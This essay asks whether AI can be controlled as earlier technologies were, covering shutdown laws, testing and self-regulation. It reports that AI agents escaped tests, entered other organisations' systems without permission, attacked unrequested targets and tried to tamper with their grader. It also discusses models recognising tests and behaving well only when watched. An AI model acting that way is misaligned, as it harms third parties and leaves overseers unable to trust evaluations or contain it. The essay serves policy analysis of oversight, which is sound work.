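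Lawmakers have tried to require an off switch. A California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down completely all copies under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar, but the EU has postponed this requirement. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, which THE Journal described in September 2026, would require them to accept shutdown, but Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

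### Systems that act by themselves

The July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents left a test and got into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, is the strongest reason to doubt that earlier technologies are a guide to AI. In Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to tamper with the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over computers across the internet. Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* that OpenAI responded in part by pausing a quarter of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. Other companies had similar but less serious cases. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic reported four in which Claude models reached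 the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed one of its own.

These incidents expose a weakness in a popular comparison between AI and medicines. Observer suggests that companies could keep developing AI as fast as they like if somebody tests each model before its release, as regulators do with drugs. But an experimental drug stays in the laboratory unless a person takes it out, whereas these models did their damage during testing, so a check before release would have come too late. Amodei's proposal to assess risks before training or internal use addresses this problem better.

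There is a good case that ordinary precautions would be enough. People set up these tests, gave the models their tools and left a route to the internet, so the failures look like the kind of negligence that boiler inspectors learned to prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system, and this applies here too, because a model cannot use a connection it doesn't have. Kaplan thinks companies can still catch specific misconduct, such as an escape or a tampered test, if they make their monitoring models more powerful as the models being monitored improve.

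One argument against comparing AI testing to boiler inspection is that AI may come to recognise and defeat the tests, which a boiler cannot do. In Anthropic's automated tests of behaviour, its larger recent models score better, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. But IT之家 reports Kaplan's caution that models are also getting better at recognising tests. Some of the improvement might therefore come from models behaving well only when they think they are being tested. Companies also read the reasoning that models write out as they work, but Brockman expects this to become less useful as models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

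The incidents so far support the first view more than the second, since better isolation would probably have prevented them. But they are weak evidence about future models, because isolation gets harder when customers want agents that can use the internet, send messages and run other programs.

### AI and the earlier cases

Altman compared AI with steam engines and electricity in *Our principles* (2026), to make the point that it will add even more to what people can do. For control, AI shares some conditions with the successes and others with the failures:

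| Condition | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few at the leading edge, many using open models |
| Easy to check? | Large computing centres yes; what happens inside them mostly no |
| Substitute | Slower or more limited AI would keep many of the benefits |
| Visible harm | Some misuse and several testing incidents, but no disaster |
| Profit or advantage | Very high for companies and governments |
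| Reversible? | Hosted models yes, downloaded copies no |

Building the leading models, like building nuclear weapons, requires equipment that few organisations have. Open-weight models are more like encryption, which anyone could copy and which export controls failed to contain. A policy that works for the leading models may therefore have no effect on open-weight ones. Profit is a greater obstacle to restraint than it was for biologists in 1974 or for governments that gave up biological weapons, and the laboratories that want a slowdown are also competing for customers and investors.

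AI is better placed than leaded petrol was in one respect, because several leaders of AI companies describe the danger themselves and are asking for regulation, while the makers of leaded petrol denied it. The criticism of Asilomar still applies, though, because people who offer to regulate themselves may also be trying to prevent outside regulation.

### Failure or an early stage

Holden Karnofsky's *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) contrasts AI with mature industries such as nuclear power, where operators regularly carry out detailed risk assessments. Karnofsky thinks research alone could take decades to bring AI to that point, so companies should adopt rough commitments early and revise them as they find flaws. By that standard, critics should treat vague promises as first drafts and ask how often companies improve them. Some have improved since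 2023, when the leading laboratories ignored a request to pause. By 2026, two of them were admitting outside evaluators and publishing figures that they had kept secret from competitors.

The laws have also come quickly by historical standards. California's took effect about three years after ChatGPT's release. American steamboats ran for 31 years before Congress passed even a weak boiler law, and aircraft carried passengers for 18 years before the first national safety law.

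A sceptic can argue that companies have revised their promises without giving up much. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies kept releasing more advanced models after calling for a slowdown. At the United Nations in September, Altman said nobody should train a system without a strong case that it would stay under human control, but no law requires anyone to make that case.

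Whether laws take effect soon enough matters more to this dispute than how many there are. Boilers changed little between 1816 and 1838, so a late law still applied to much the same machine. OpenAI's models went from fluent conversation to solving open mathematical problems in about four years, and Pachocki thinks AI could produce an avalanche of improvements to its own training as early as 2027. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is right, the danger he describes could arrive between March and September 2027, before the first of the EU's postponed duties begins in December 2027 and the first compulsory audits start in Illinois in 2028. If the danger arrives several years later than he estimates, those laws will have had time to work and lawmakers will have had time to correct them.
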